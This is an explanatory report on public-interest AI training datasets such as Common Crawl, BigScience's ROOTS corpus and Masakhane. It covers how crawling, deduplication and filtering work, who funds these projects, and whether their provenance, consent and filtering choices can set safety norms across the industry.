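# Public-interest training datasets and whether they can set safety norms for AI models

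## What public-interest datasets are and how training data shapes a model

A public-interest dataset is one that a nonprofit, a public body or a research consortium builds for wide use. The datasets discussed here are mostly text, and developers use them to train language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. A language model gets most of its abilities from text that other people wrote, so whoever gathers that text makes some early decisions about the model when choosing what to include, whose permission to ask for and what records to keep. The gatherer is often much smaller than the companies that use its work. Common Crawl, a nonprofit whose archive of web pages has been used to train many of the best-known models, has about 18 staff.

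If such organisations made careful decisions and everyone else copied them, they could raise standards across the industry with relatively few resources. Finding out whether that happens requires evidence and some basic knowledge of how training works.

### Pretraining

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. *Release of largest trained open-science multilingual language model ever*, an announcement from France's national research organisation, CNRS, describes the process. The model predicts the next word of a text, a program checks the prediction against the actual word, and the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) change accordingly.

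The model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gave probability p to the token that came next, its loss on that token is −log p. The loss is about 0.69 when p is 0.5 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01. Pretraining lowers the average loss over the corpus, which is the collection of text that the developer has assembled for training.

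This formula does not account for whether a sentence is true, lawful to copy or safe to repeat. Each token counts equally, whether it comes from a chemistry textbook or an abusive forum post. A developer who wants the model to treat these sources differently has to do so through the choice of text or later training.

Models go through a good deal more training after pretraining. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published the data and code for every stage of a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a US nonprofit. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The next stage used 100 billion tokens of selected text with many maths and coding problems, and the one after that used up to 100 billion more to teach the model to handle long documents. The last stage was post-training, in which developers train a model on example answers, on pairs of better and worse answers,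 and with rewards for correct results. Post-training can greatly change how a model responds, so the pretraining corpus is only one influence on the finished model's behaviour.

### From web page to corpus

The process starts with a web crawl, in which a program fetches pages automatically by following links. No crawler can fetch everything, so a good deal of selection happens before any filtering. Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, prioritises sites partly by their harmonic centrality. A site's harmonic centrality is the sum of 1/d over all other sites, where d is the smallest number of links it takes to get from the other site to this one. Sites that many others can reach in a few clicks therefore get higher priority. The Mozilla Foundation's *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (2024) points out that, as a result, the sites of digitally marginalised communities are less likely to be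 included, while English dominates.

Next, software extracts the main text from each page, discards menus, footers and advertisements, and then removes duplicates. *CuraWeb* (2026) describes an English corpus built from twelve years of Common Crawl's archives. Its developers computed a fingerprint for each document, which identical texts share, and kept one document per fingerprint. This reduced the corpus from 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion, so more than three quarters of the documents were exact repeats.

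Such fingerprints miss a copy that differs by one comma. To find near-copies, developers use a method called MinHash. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) used it for a model trained partly on Common Crawl pages up to October 2025. MinHash breaks each document into short overlapping sequences of words, turns every sequence into a number with a hash function, and keeps the lowest number. The chance that two documents have the same lowest number equals the fraction of their combined sequences that they share. Repeating this with many hash functions takes little computation and gives an estimate of how similar the two documents are.

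The next step is filtering, which takes two forms. Quality filters remove garbled, repetitive or empty text, while content filters remove documents or passages because of what they say. CuraWeb's developers used a blocklist of spam and adult sites, which does some of both, and it removed another 2.3 billion documents. The JoyAI team trained language models to score every document on eight measures, including safety, grammar and information density.

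Finally, before pretraining begins, the developer decides on a mix, which determines how often the model sees the pages that passed the filters. Ettinger and colleagues released a pool of 9 trillion cleaned tokens, but they trained on a mix of about 6 trillion and deliberately repeated some of the better documents.

### Why the data matters for safety

Training data affects what a model knows, what it tends to say and do, and what outsiders can check about it.

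Knowledge is the most direct of these. The privacy paper *Position* (2025) cites a finding by the firm Truffle Security that Common Crawl's December 2024 archive contained roughly 12,000 working passwords and access keys. Of these, 63% appeared on more than one page, so a program that only removes duplicate pages would leave many of them in place. A model trained on the archive could therefore have learned these secrets, though the finding doesn't show that any particular model would repeat one on request. Similarly, leaving more dangerous knowledge out of the training data, such as how to make a weapon, makes it harder for a model to recite, though the model could still work some of it out or look it up.

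The link between training data and a model's behaviour is looser. According to the Mozilla Foundation, Common Crawl leaves hate speech in its archive so that researchers can study it. The Foundation worries that models trained on this text might produce harmful outputs. That is plausible, but developers use post-training to suppress such outputs, and only experiments can settle how much of the original tendency remains.

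Being able to check what a model was trained on gets less attention than it should. CNRS notes that when a model's training data is secret, nobody outside can tell whether it worked out an answer or had already seen it. Ettinger and colleagues describe a serious case in reinforcement learning (training by reward), which researchers often test on models whose earlier training data is secret. If that data included the test questions, meaningless rewards can appear to work as well as real ones. The same concern applies to safety tests, since a model trained on the test may pass it from memory. With an open corpus, researchers can at least search for the questions.

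### Four examples and who pays for them

Common Crawl is a US charity with 501(c)(3) status. The entrepreneur Gil Elbaz founded it in 2007 and still chairs the board, and it names the Elbaz Family Foundation as its primary funder. Amazon sponsors the hosting. The organisation publishes a new crawl about once a month, typically of more than two billion pages, which anyone can download for free.

AI companies have also given money to Common Crawl. Its *Setting the Record Straight* (2025), a reply to a critical article in The Atlantic, calls these donations "a small fraction" of the organisation's needs. That may well be true of its history as a whole, but two gifts made up about 39% of its revenue in 2023. OpenAI and Anthropic gave $250,000 each that year, according to PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*, and Cause IQ, which compiles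 data on nonprofits, puts total revenue for the year at about $1.3 million.

Common Crawl sets few rules for what it collects. Its crawler, CCBot, obeys robots.txt, a file that lists what automated crawlers may fetch from a website. But according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the archive has no filter for copyright, personal information or quality.

BigScience was a temporary project with a lot more rules. The AI company Hugging Face launched it in 2021, and BigScience's *Short history* describes it as a one-year research workshop. The French state supplied the expensive part, 5 million hours of processing on a public supercomputer called Jean Zay. The project's two main products were ROOTS, a multilingual corpus, and BLOOM, a language model trained on it (Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues, 2022, *BigScience*). BigScience's ethical charter committed its members to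 values such as openness, inclusivity and responsibility. BigScience's *Data Governance* adds a right for individuals and groups to control whether public resources include their language data. The charter applies only to members, while BLOOM's licence, which forbids malicious use, applies to anyone who downloads the model.

Masakhane is a grassroots community of researchers who build datasets and tools for African languages. A formal body, the Masakhane Research Foundation in Kenya, now anchors the Masakhane African Languages Hub, which plans to expand datasets for more than 50 languages. Its money is a mixture:

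- The Gates Foundation's *Masakhane Research Foundation* (2025) records a private grant of $4,998,785 over 40 months.
- The UK government's *UK to champion how AI can supercharge growth* (2026) announces public support for the Hub through a development programme, AI4D, that Britain and Canada run with additional Swedish funds.
- Google's philanthropic arm, Google.org, backs the Hub's call for new datasets, according to HapaKenya's *Masakhane Hub launches landmark funding initiative to scale AI* (2026).

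Research ICT Africa's *Architecting African linguistic sovereignty* lists the Hub's rules for treating people who contribute language: explain, in a language they understand, how the data will be used, use it only for the purposes they agreed to, and share the benefits with them. The article also states that the Hub aims to be "the standard-setter". Common Crawl has shown less ambition to set standards.

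A data trust is a legal arrangement for controlling access to data, and any of these groups could in principle adopt one. As the University of Cambridge describes it, people pool their legal rights over data, and trustees decide on their behalf who may use it. Under the central rule in the Open Data Institute's *Defining a data trust*, the trustees have a legally binding duty to act in the beneficiaries' best interests. Funding varies here too. Tech Monitor reported that the British government funded three short pilots in 2019, on the illegal wildlife trade, food waste and public services in Greenwich, while a private donation from the Patrick J McGovern Foundation supports Cambridge's Data Trusts Initiative. Data trusts for AI training are newer. *Govern the Model, Not Only the Data* (2026) describes one that the London gallery Serpentine set up with 15 British choirs.

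"Public-interest" and "publicly funded" therefore mean different things. Common Crawl is a privately financed nonprofit, BigScience was started by a company and used a state's computer, and Masakhane takes money from both governments and foundations. A ministry that lends a project a supercomputer can ask for good documentation in return. Common Crawl doesn't depend on government support, so a government that wanted it to filter or document its data differently would have to persuade it or pass a law.

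### What would count as setting a norm

These standards concern provenance, consent and content filtering. Provenance is the record of where a document came from, what licence it carried and how it was later processed. For a corpus of billions of web pages, that record usually lacks detail.

Consent has a long history in medical research, where the standard is fairly demanding. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (2026) explains that participants ideally learn what researchers can use their data for, how long they can keep it, and with whom and on what terms they can share it. Even in medical research, this standard weakens when someone reuses an old dataset for a new purpose. Most people who wrote something on the web were never told any of this or asked for consent, and many apparently would have wanted to be. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) reports a survey in which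 90% of the public opposed letting companies train on copyrighted material without explicit consent. Among people who work on AI, 64% opposed it and 31% favoured it.

A norm is a practice that developers follow because others do or expect it, whether or not a law requires it. In one small example, CuraWeb's developers chose to process their text in the same way as two earlier corpora, DCLM and FineWeb. They said this was to keep their results comparable with established baselines. That reason was unrelated to safety, and careless practices could spread in the same way as careful ones.

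Whether a project follows a proposed standard, whether others copy it, and whether it changes models are separate questions. For example, CuraWeb has a blocklist of spam and adult sites, and anyone with the finished corpus can search it for blocked addresses to see whether the developers did what they described. Copying is also partly visible, since the developers built their list partly from public ones and so relied on other people's judgement about which sites to exclude.

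Neither fact shows that a model behaves any differently. To find that out, a researcher has to train two models on corpora that differ only in the filter, give both the same post-training, and compare them. This is expensive. Ettinger and colleagues needed about 56 days on 1,024 specialised chips for a single model of 32 billion parameters, at a cost they estimate at $2.75 million. Pretraining and its two follow-up stages took 47 of those days. Researchers therefore run most such comparisons on much smaller models. Ettinger and colleagues did so when choosing their data, but they warn that small models can score no better than chance on some tasks, with differences that are hard to tell from noise. A filter that seems to have no effect on a small model may still affect a large one.

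## How one dataset's choices reach many models

A filter can only affect a model that trains on the text it cleaned. A small organisation can therefore influence many models only if other developers build on its data, which they usually do through one or two intermediaries. For example, a nonprofit gathers web pages, a second group turns them into a corpus, and a third trains a model on it. Each later group can add to the earlier choices and sometimes undo them.

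### From crawl to model

Common Crawl publishes web pages almost as it found them. *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (2026) describes the three formats each crawl comes in: raw responses from web servers, metadata about each page, and plain text with the page's code removed. According to Common Crawl's *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), that month's crawl took two weeks and captured 2.20 billion pages from 41.2 million hosts. About a third of the addresses were new to the archive. The uncompressed crawl takes up 382 tebibytes (about 420 terabytes).

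Developers rarely train on raw Common Crawl data. They use a derived corpus, a cleaned and filtered version that often comes from someone else. Common Crawl's list of these includes C4, which Google made in 2019 to train its T5 models; Pile-CC, from the research group EleutherAI in 2020; and FineWeb, from Hugging Face in 2024. Companies have therefore written many of the filters applied to the nonprofit's crawl.

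The filters differ a good deal. Google's researchers removed every page that contained a word from a crowdsourced list of obscenities. The list mainly targets pornography, but using it also removed harmless pages from LGBTQ communities. EleutherAI trained a classifier, a program that sorts documents into categories, to recognise pages resembling text from links that Reddit users had shared and upvoted at least three times. It then adjusted how close the resemblance had to be until the corpus was the size it wanted.

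Model builders often take such corpora with the filters already applied. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026) drew on three corpora derived from Common Crawl (Dolma 3, DCLM and FineWeb-Edu) to train a small language model. It kept the filters that came with them and trained no quality classifier of its own, though it selected further by estimating how much each sample would help with the target abilities. It also removed duplicates, mostly pages that appeared in more than one of the three corpora, which cut the pool by 11.6%. A developer who mixes several public corpora may therefore have fewer independent sources than it seems.

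*DataOrchestra* (2026) describes a model that learns how to clean individual documents for pretraining. The model's general-purpose examples came from four public corpora, all derived from Common Crawl, and one of the four was C4. The word list that Google's researchers adopted in 2019 to filter C4 therefore still affected which pages a new cleaning system saw seven years later.

Leaving a page out of a dataset has a more lasting effect than including it. Later developers can delete a page that Common Crawl kept, but, as Paris (2026) points out in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, no later filter can recover a page that the crawler never fetched. Paris, a research engineer at Common Crawl, lists nine corpora that come directly from its archive and observes that their makers compete on filtering while taking the archive as given. A page that C4 dropped is easier to recover because developers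 can return to the original crawl, but they would have to repeat much of the work that made C4 attractive.

### What Baack found

The most detailed study of Common Crawl's role, *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (Baack, 2024), is now a little old. Baack interviewed the organisation's director and main crawl engineer in mid-2023, for about 40 minutes each. Common Crawl had only three employees at the time, so Baack also read its website, the engineer's slides, posts from its public mailing list, and published interviews with its founder, Gil Elbaz, and two former directors. For a longer version published by the Mozilla Foundation, Baack checked the papers behind text-generating models released between 2019 and October 2023 to see which had used Common Crawl, and in what form. Baack didn't interview the people who built those models, so the study is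 stronger on Common Crawl's motives than on theirs.

Elbaz left Google in 2007, worried that the company's store of data would give it a monopoly on innovation. He founded Common Crawl to give smaller companies and researchers the kind of data that only search engines had. Its decision to leave hate speech in the archive follows from that aim, since it can't know what its users will want to study.

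Baack argues that this works badly for training language models because nobody is clearly responsible for harmful text. Common Crawl expects its users to filter, but many rely on a popular version filtered with fairly crude methods. Baack also credits Common Crawl with making AI easier to scrutinise and letting researchers outside the richest companies build models. The remedies in the Mozilla Foundation's version include requiring AI developers to say when they have used Common Crawl, and having dedicated intermediaries filter the archive openly and keep the filters up to date.

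Baack's criticism of the filters was mainly about C4 and Pile-CC, and newer corpora use more sophisticated filters. *CORTEX* (2026), for example, describes a corpus whose developers score pages on causal reasoning, explanation, factual accuracy and quality of expression. The paper compares this process with those behind C4, FineWeb, DCLM and NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC, none of which assessed causal reasoning. These criteria are good for finding text that makes a model more capable, but they have little to do with safety, since a clear and accurate guide to making a poison could score well on all four.

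### How much of the training text a filter reaches

Baack writes that more than 80% of the tokens for GPT-3, the OpenAI model behind the first version of ChatGPT, came from Common Crawl, while others put the share at 60%. Both figures are correct and come from OpenAI's 2020 paper on the model, *Language Models Are Few-Shot Learners*.

OpenAI had collected about 499 billion tokens, of which 410 billion, or 82%, came from a filtered version of Common Crawl. But it gave Common Crawl a weight of only 60% in the training mix, and gave smaller sources that it considered better more weight than their share of the tokens. Training used 300 billion tokens in all, about 180 billion of them from Common Crawl. That was less than half of the Common Crawl tokens OpenAI had available, while the model went through Wikipedia about three times.

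The 60% figure is the one to use when asking how far Common Crawl's choices could have affected GPT-3, since a model learns only from the text it sees. The same goes for any filter. A rough formula for how much harmful text a model sees is:

exposure = Σ sᵢ × pᵢ × mᵢ

Here sᵢ is the share of the training mix that comes from source i, pᵢ is the proportion of that source that was harmful before filtering (its prevalence), and mᵢ is the fraction of the harmful text that the filter misses, which is 1 for an unfiltered source. The Σ sums these products over all sources.

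Suppose that a public dataset makes up 30% of a model's training text, that 1% of the dataset is harmful before filtering, and that its makers filter out 90% of the harmful text. The other 70% of the training text comes from unfiltered sources that are also 1% harmful. Harmful text from the public dataset then makes up 0.30 × 0.01 × 0.10, or 0.03%, of the training text, and harmful text from the other sources makes up 0.70 × 0.01, or 0.70%. The total is 0.73%, compared with 1% if nobody had filtered anything. In a training run of 6 trillion tokens, that would mean about 44 billion harmful tokens instead of 60 billion.

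A few variations show which numbers matter most:

| Situation | Harmful share of training text |
|---|---|
| No filtering | 1.00% |
| Public source is 30% of the mix, filter catches 90% | 0.73% |
| Public source is 30% of the mix, filter catches everything | 0.70% |
| Public source is 60% of the mix, filter catches 90% | 0.46% |
| Filter catches 90% in every source | 0.10% |

Persuading other developers to use the dataset more, or to run the same filter on their own text, would achieve far more than perfecting the filter, which helps very little here. Although the people who make a public dataset control how well it is filtered, the developers who train on it decide how much of their training data it makes up.

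The result changes if harmful text is unevenly spread. Suppose the public source is still 30% of the mix, but 3% of it is harmful. The other 70% is mostly edited books and journals, and only 0.2% of it is harmful. Without a filter, 1.04% of the whole mix is harmful. Applying the same 90% filter to the public source alone lowers that to 0.23%. The filter's effect depends on the dataset's share of the harmful text, which for a web crawl may be much larger than its share of all the text.

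When a corpus passes from one team to the next, a second filter helps only if it catches harmful text that the first one missed. If two filters each miss 10% of harmful text and their mistakes are independent, only 1% gets through both. But if both teams use the same word list, their filters will miss the same pages, and the second will catch nothing new.

All of this concerns a model's training data, and there is no reason to expect that removing a quarter of the harmful text from that data would make the model a quarter less harmful.

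### Why developers choose one dataset over another

How widely a dataset is used depends on developers, who mostly choose datasets for reasons other than safety, such as size and price. Common Crawl's director told Baack that a web crawler is difficult to start and operate, and that without Common Crawl, a researcher who needs a billion pages would have a lot of work to do before beginning a study. Common Crawl provides those pages for free.

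RedPajama-V2, one of the corpora in *DataOrchestra*, comes with its pages sorted into three quality levels. A developer can use only the best level without building a classifier, which is convenient but also means accepting another team's idea of quality.

A free public dataset can feel legally safe to use while leaving most of the risk with the user. *CORTEX* justifies its use of Common Crawl by citing Common Crawl's terms, which it describes as allowing any use, including commercial use. But Common Crawl doesn't own the copyright in other people's pages, so its permission can't settle whether a developer may train on them. Its terms also require users to cover its losses from claims over copyright and over the use of its data in AI systems. The News Media Alliance's *Letter to Common Crawl* (2026) quotes the relevant clauses.

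The last reason is comparability, which may do the most to keep an established dataset in use. BigScience included Common Crawl text in its corpus partly because leaving it out might have invalidated comparisons with earlier models. A team that tests a new training method on unusual data can't easily tell whether the method or the data produced the result. This puts a new, more carefully filtered dataset at a disadvantage, at least at first, because few published results will be comparable with results from it. If that dataset became the usual choice, researchers would have the same reason to keep using it.

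### Text that comes from elsewhere

The largest AI companies depend less on public datasets than other developers. Baack noted that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and, more recently, OpenAI had their own crawlers. If Common Crawl began removing dangerous material, those crawlers would still collect it.

Companies also buy text. *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (Tobitt, 2026) is a running list of publishers that have sued AI companies or made deals with them. In June 2026 the Brazilian newspaper Folha settled its lawsuit against OpenAI with a commercial agreement. When a company licenses text privately, the two sides negotiate the conditions, and a public dataset's rules don't apply.

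Finally, developers increasingly use models to write training text. *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026) describes a model that handles both images and text. Its developers started with a text corpus from an earlier model and filtered it from 10.5 trillion tokens down to 8.4 trillion. They then used models to rewrite web pages that had failed quality filters, because they thought many contained useful information in a messy form, and to write long English textbooks. A filter's rejection of a page is evidently less final than it used to be, and the same technique could bring back material that someone had removed for reasons other than quality.

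Still, much synthetic text begins with a web page. The Youtu team searched an existing corpus for material to use in its textbooks, and NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC includes rewritten pages from Common Crawl. The original selection of pages then has some influence on the synthetic text, although that influence is harder to see.

### Soofi S: a public project built on a company's data

This process can also start with companies and end with a public-interest project, as it did with Soofi S, a German-English language model from 2026. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) describes how a consortium built the model with money from Germany's Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs and Energy. The model is "sovereign" partly because the consortium trained it in Munich, on computers that Deutsche Telekom operates, under European data-protection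 rules.

Most of the data, however, came from NVIDIA, the chip company, which had released it publicly. The pool for the first phase of training held about 23 trillion tokens, counting repeats. Nemotron-CC, NVIDIA's filtered and partly rewritten version of Common Crawl, supplied about 11.6 trillion of them. NVIDIA's collections of code, mathematics, science and example answers bring its contribution to about 19 trillion, or 82% of the pool.

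NVIDIA had used classifiers to sort web pages into quality tiers, and the Soofi team used those tiers directly. The team repeated the best pages and the synthetic text several times and dropped the medium tier. Later in training, it added example answers from NVIDIA's collections, including a set on safety. So a company outside the consortium had selected most of the web pages and some of the examples of safe behaviour.

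The team had more influence over the German text. It gave German 7.2% of the first phase and 15.3% of the second, whereas NVIDIA's original recipe gave about 5% to all non-English languages combined. Much of the German came from HPLT, a European project that builds its corpus from Common Crawl and the Internet Archive. The team kept only the top tenth of HPLT's pages by educational quality, and in the first phase it repeated them more than eight times because good German text was scarce. But some of the German was machine-translated from English pages in Nemotron-CC.

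The consortium had sensible reasons for doing this. Soofi S also uses the design of an NVIDIA model, Nemotron 3 Nano, and Droste and colleagues explain that this let them isolate the effect of their own data mix by comparing the two models. Building a separate English corpus of similar quality would have taken a lot of time and money. The consortium was also unusually open about its choices. It published token counts for every source, without which outsiders couldn't calculate NVIDIA's share, and it estimates that someone else could rebuild about 99% of the mix from publicly available data. The main exception is a commercially licensed archive of German newspapers and trade publications.

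In this case, public funding gave considerable control over language, hardware and documentation, but less over which English web pages the model was trained on. A ministry that wanted a model to follow the ministry's own content standards would have to pay for filtering as well as training, or persuade NVIDIA to change its filters.

### Who pays for Common Crawl

Nemotron-CC, HPLT and most of the other corpora here start at least partly from Common Crawl, so critics have asked whether its donors influence what it does. In April 2026 the News/Media Alliance, which represents publishers, quantified the donors' involvement during a dispute over the archive. *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that American publishers want their work removed from it.

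In a footnote to its letter, the News Media Alliance says that donors with direct or close ties to "leading generative AI companies or data brokers" gave over 60% of the money donated to Common Crawl in 2024 and made up at least 8 of its 13 donors. It adds that more than half of those donations came from Anthropic, OpenAI and the Schmidt Foundation, and that 2023 was similar. It cites Common Crawl's tax filings for both years.

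In the Commoncrawl Foundation's *Form 990-PF* for 2023, gifts from OpenAI and Anthropic, plus $100,000 from Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that backs AI companies, make up 46% of all contributions. Adding the Allen Institute for AI and the search company DuckDuckGo brings the share to 52%. Getting above 60% requires counting practically every donor other than the Elbaz Family Foundation, including a charitable fund at Stanford University. Calling 2023 "similar" is therefore a stretch, although AI money was clearly a large part of the total.

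For 2024, the Alliance's figure is possible but harder to confirm. Grantable, a website that compiles tax filings, lists Common Crawl's revenue that year as $1,467,641. A second profile, Grantable's *Commoncrawl Foundation*, lists a $500,000 gift from the Elbaz foundation, about 34% of the total. If that gift doesn't count as AI money, about nine-tenths of the remaining revenue must count for the Alliance's figure to be right. The Alliance's letter doesn't name all eight donors, and it is unclear how the Alliance classified Elbaz, who might count as a data broker because he founded a company that sold location data.

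The change over three years is clearer than the exact percentage for any one of them:

| Year | Revenue | Spending | Elbaz foundation's gift | Gift as share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $451,447 | $170,140 | $450,000 | nearly 100% |
| 2023 | $1,297,813 | $600,149 | $500,000 | 39% |
| 2024 | $1,467,641 | $1,326,638 | $500,000 | 34% |

Common Crawl had answered the general accusation in November 2025, five months before the letter. Its executive director, Rich Skrenta, wrote that such donations are a small fraction of its needs and that no donor has any control over what it collects, publishes or removes. The first claim is hard to reconcile with the accounts, since in 2023 the gifts from OpenAI and Anthropic alone equalled 83% of what Common Crawl spent. Skrenta may have been including costs that don't appear in those figures, such as the hosting that Amazon sponsors. According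 to PPC Land, he told The Atlantic that running Common Crawl costs "millions of dollars", more than it recorded spending in any of these years.

Skrenta's assurance about control is more plausible, at least about the past. Common Crawl's policy of filtering very little is much older than its donations from OpenAI and Anthropic, so those companies can't have caused it. It is harder to say whether Common Crawl could now adopt a policy they disliked, such as the ban on using its archive for AI that the News Media Alliance wants. The AI companies might respond by withdrawing their support, and the Elbaz foundation's gift equalled only 38% of what Common Crawl spent in 2024. By then it was paying its executive director and chief technology officer about $350,000 between them, whereas a year earlier it had reported no employee who earned more than $50,000. The risk of losing donations could influence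 its decisions even if no donor gave it instructions.

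## BigScience and the ROOTS corpus

BigScience tried to make decisions about its data before training began, whereas Common Crawl collects pages first and leaves most decisions about them to other people. BigScience's members wrote down their values, chose many of the sources by hand and designed an organisation to look after the data. They produced ROOTS, a 1.6-terabyte corpus in 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages, and BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model. The project is probably the fullest attempt so far to build a large corpus around stated values. Much of the plan worked, but the parts that needed a permanent organisation mostly did not.

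### A thousand volunteers and a deadline

BigScience grew out of conversations in late 2020 and early 2021 between Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and two people from the public bodies behind the French supercomputer Jean Zay. Akiki and colleagues explain that the aim was to train a very large language model in the open. Companies were training such models privately, with no oversight from other researchers or the people the models might harm.

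More than 1,200 people registered for BigScience, and Akiki and colleagues could trace direct contributions from 365 of them. Participants, most of them volunteers, formed 30 working groups on subjects from engineering to law. BigScience wasn't a legal entity, so it couldn't pay contributors or buy licences for text. Staying informal made it easier for people in industry to join, since they needed less approval from their employers. But decisions by consensus were slow, and Hugging Face often had to supply staff so that the project could meet its deadlines. Akiki and colleagues doubt that the project would have achieved as much without those staff.

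BigScience's most important deadline was to have the corpus ready when the supercomputer became available. Training BLOOM took about three and a half months on 384 graphics processors. To prepare the corpus, the working groups had to set rules for governing data, choose sources, and prepare and analyse the text. They did much of this at the same time, though ideally they would have done it in that order, and several of the project's compromises resulted from the overlap.

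Akiki and colleagues say that a few engineering and modelling groups could have trained a multilingual model with far fewer resources by filtering an existing web corpus. Most of the additional people in BigScience were there to make the project more responsible and inclusive.

### Choosing the sources

The choice of languages depended a good deal on who took part. According to *BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022), the organisers started with eight of the world's most widely spoken languages and looked for fluent speakers. They expanded Swahili to a group of Niger-Congo languages, and Hindi and Urdu to a group of Indic ones, on the advice of language communities. Any three people fluent in another language could add it if they agreed to choose its sources and guide the processing.

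Volunteers then listed possible sources in a shared catalogue, partly at hackathons that BigScience ran with Masakhane, Machine Learning Tokyo and LatinX in AI. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier et al., 2023) reports that they identified 252 sources, with at least 21 for each language category. The catalogue contained descriptions of the sources rather than their text, much of which participants collected at a later hackathon.

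Many of the sources were websites. BigScience retrieved their pages from 18 of Common Crawl's archives from 2020 and 2021 rather than crawling the sites itself. Its members called this method pseudo-crawling. They began with 614 web domains and got usable text from 539.

Together with code and existing datasets, these hand-picked sources made up 62% of ROOTS. The other 38% came from OSCAR, a corpus that other researchers had already extracted from Common Crawl's February 2021 archive. Including OSCAR kept BLOOM comparable with earlier models and filled a shortage of text. Without it, BigScience would have had about a third less text than it needed to make the best use of its computing time.

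The 62% figure covers text from sources that people chose. Some of that text still came through Common Crawl, and its writers did not necessarily agree to its use. Laurençon and colleagues admit that using crawled text conflicted with their commitment to consent, because it is nearly impossible to identify everyone who wrote it and ask them. They have the same concern about some of the hand-picked datasets, including WuDao, a web corpus that supplied much of the Chinese text.

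BigScience did get explicit permission from some providers, including the French newspaper Le Monde and the Allen Institute for AI, which manages S2ORC, a large collection of scientific papers.

Careful selection also couldn't create text that didn't exist online. English made up 30% of ROOTS and Simplified Chinese 16%. The Niger-Congo languages, which Masakhane's community had helped to document, totaled about 0.4 gigabytes, or less than 0.03% of the corpus, and more than half of that was Swahili. BigScience had 170 kilobytes of text in Chitumbuka, a language of Malawi and Zambia, which is less than most novels contain.

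This seems to have affected what BLOOM could do. Le Scao and colleagues tested its translations using a standard 0-to-100 measure of overlap with a human translation. BLOOM scored 45.0 from English to French but only 1.3 from Swahili to Yoruba. From Swahili to English, however, it scored 37.4, ahead of a smaller model trained specifically for translation. A fairly small amount of Swahili in the training data was apparently enough when the other language was English.

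### Filters set by native speakers

BigScience, unusually, wanted its filters to remove only spam, stray computer code and machine-generated pages. Le Scao and colleagues define good text as "written by humans for humans", whatever its subject or grammar, and they wanted the people who chose the sources to decide what the corpus was about.

Each filter gave a page a score. One measured the share of common grammatical words, such as "the" and "of" in English, because pages written to trick search engines often have few of them. Another used perplexity, the exponential of a model's average loss per token. BigScience trained small models on the openings of Wikipedia articles and removed web pages that were extremely improbable under those models. It set these limits loosely so the corpus wouldn't sound like an encyclopedia.

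A third filter looked for repeated characters. It counted every overlapping sequence of n characters on a page and calculated:

repetition = (combined count of the k most common sequences) ÷ (count of all sequences)

With n = 3, the text "ok_ok_good_ok" contains 11 character sequences, 9 of them different. The two most common, "ok_" and "_ok", appear twice each. BigScience set k, the number of top sequences counted, to the square root of the number of different sequences, rounded down, which is 3 here. The top three counts are 2, 2 and 1, so the score is 5/11, or about 0.45. Short pages would score too high if k were always 1, and long pages would if k covered every repeated sequence.

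Native speakers decided where to set the limits. They used a tool that showed which pages each setting would remove, and adjusted the settings for their own language. BigScience used OSCAR only for the 13 languages in which it could find people to do this. Laurençon and colleagues give the share of OSCAR documents that the filters removed in each:

| Language | Documents removed |
|---|---|
| Basque | 5.2% |
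| Indonesian | 10.4% |
| Portuguese | 12.6% |
| Urdu | 15.8% |
| Spanish | 16.9% |
| French | 17.0% |
| English | 17.2% |
| Arabic | 20.3% |
| Catalan | 21.1% |
| Vietnamese | 21.3% |
| Chinese | 23.1% |
| Hindi | 25.7% |
| Bengali | 48.8% |

The ninefold difference between the Bengali and Basque percentages is not a reliable measure of web quality in the two languages. Bengali pages may have contained more spam, but the Bengali volunteers may also have been stricter, or the filters may have worked poorly on Bengali text. The percentages don't show how much each of these contributed, or how the filters affected BLOOM.

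The closest thing to a content filter was a list of flagged words for each language. Google's list for C4 had removed harmless pages from LGBTQ communities, and BigScience's instructions seem designed to avoid that. Contributors had to keep only words used almost exclusively in pornography and remove medical and everyday terms, all insults, and every word referring to race or sexual orientation from the lists. A page failed if too many of its words were on the list, and about 1% of documents in each language failed.

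The filters were a very limited safety measure. A racist essay or a guide to making a bomb could pass every filter if a person had written it in ordinary prose. This was consistent with BigScience's view that people should control content by choosing sources, but nobody had chosen the individual sites in OSCAR.

Choosing sources may have worked better than filtering. Even after filtering, English pages from OSCAR tended to contain more flagged words than those from the catalogue. *The ROOTS Search Tool* (Piktus, Akiki and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar difference in a search for the phrase "Two Muslims". Many of the OSCAR passages mentioned violence or terrorism, while those from Wikipedia, scientific papers and the hand-picked websites were more varied. When BLOOM was asked to continue the phrase "Two Muslims walked into" ten times, four of its answers mentioned guns or death. Other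 researchers had reported 66% for GPT-3. Ten attempts are far too few to show that BLOOM was less biased, and they can't show which source was responsible.

BigScience also tried to remove personal information from OSCAR, which it considered the riskiest source. Simple pattern-matching rules replaced email addresses, phone and card numbers, social media handles and internet addresses, but not names. One team had built a tool that could recognise names in over 100 languages, but BigScience didn't use it on ROOTS because there was too much text, nobody had fully assessed how the changes would affect a model, and the training date was too close.

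### The Data Stewardship Organization

BigScience's most original idea concerned what should happen to the data afterwards. Jernite, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Data Governance in the Age of Large-Scale Data-Driven Language Technology*, proposed an international network with six kinds of participant:

- **Rights-holders** have legal rights over the text, including privacy rights, and decide whether to share it.
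- **Providers**, such as newspapers and archives, bring text into the network.
- **Hosts** store the text, prepare it and control access to it.
- **Modelers** are the researchers and developers who want to train on it.
- **Helpers** include lawyers and groups that represent people affected by the technology.
- **The Data Stewardship Organization** brings the others together and supplies standard contracts and software.

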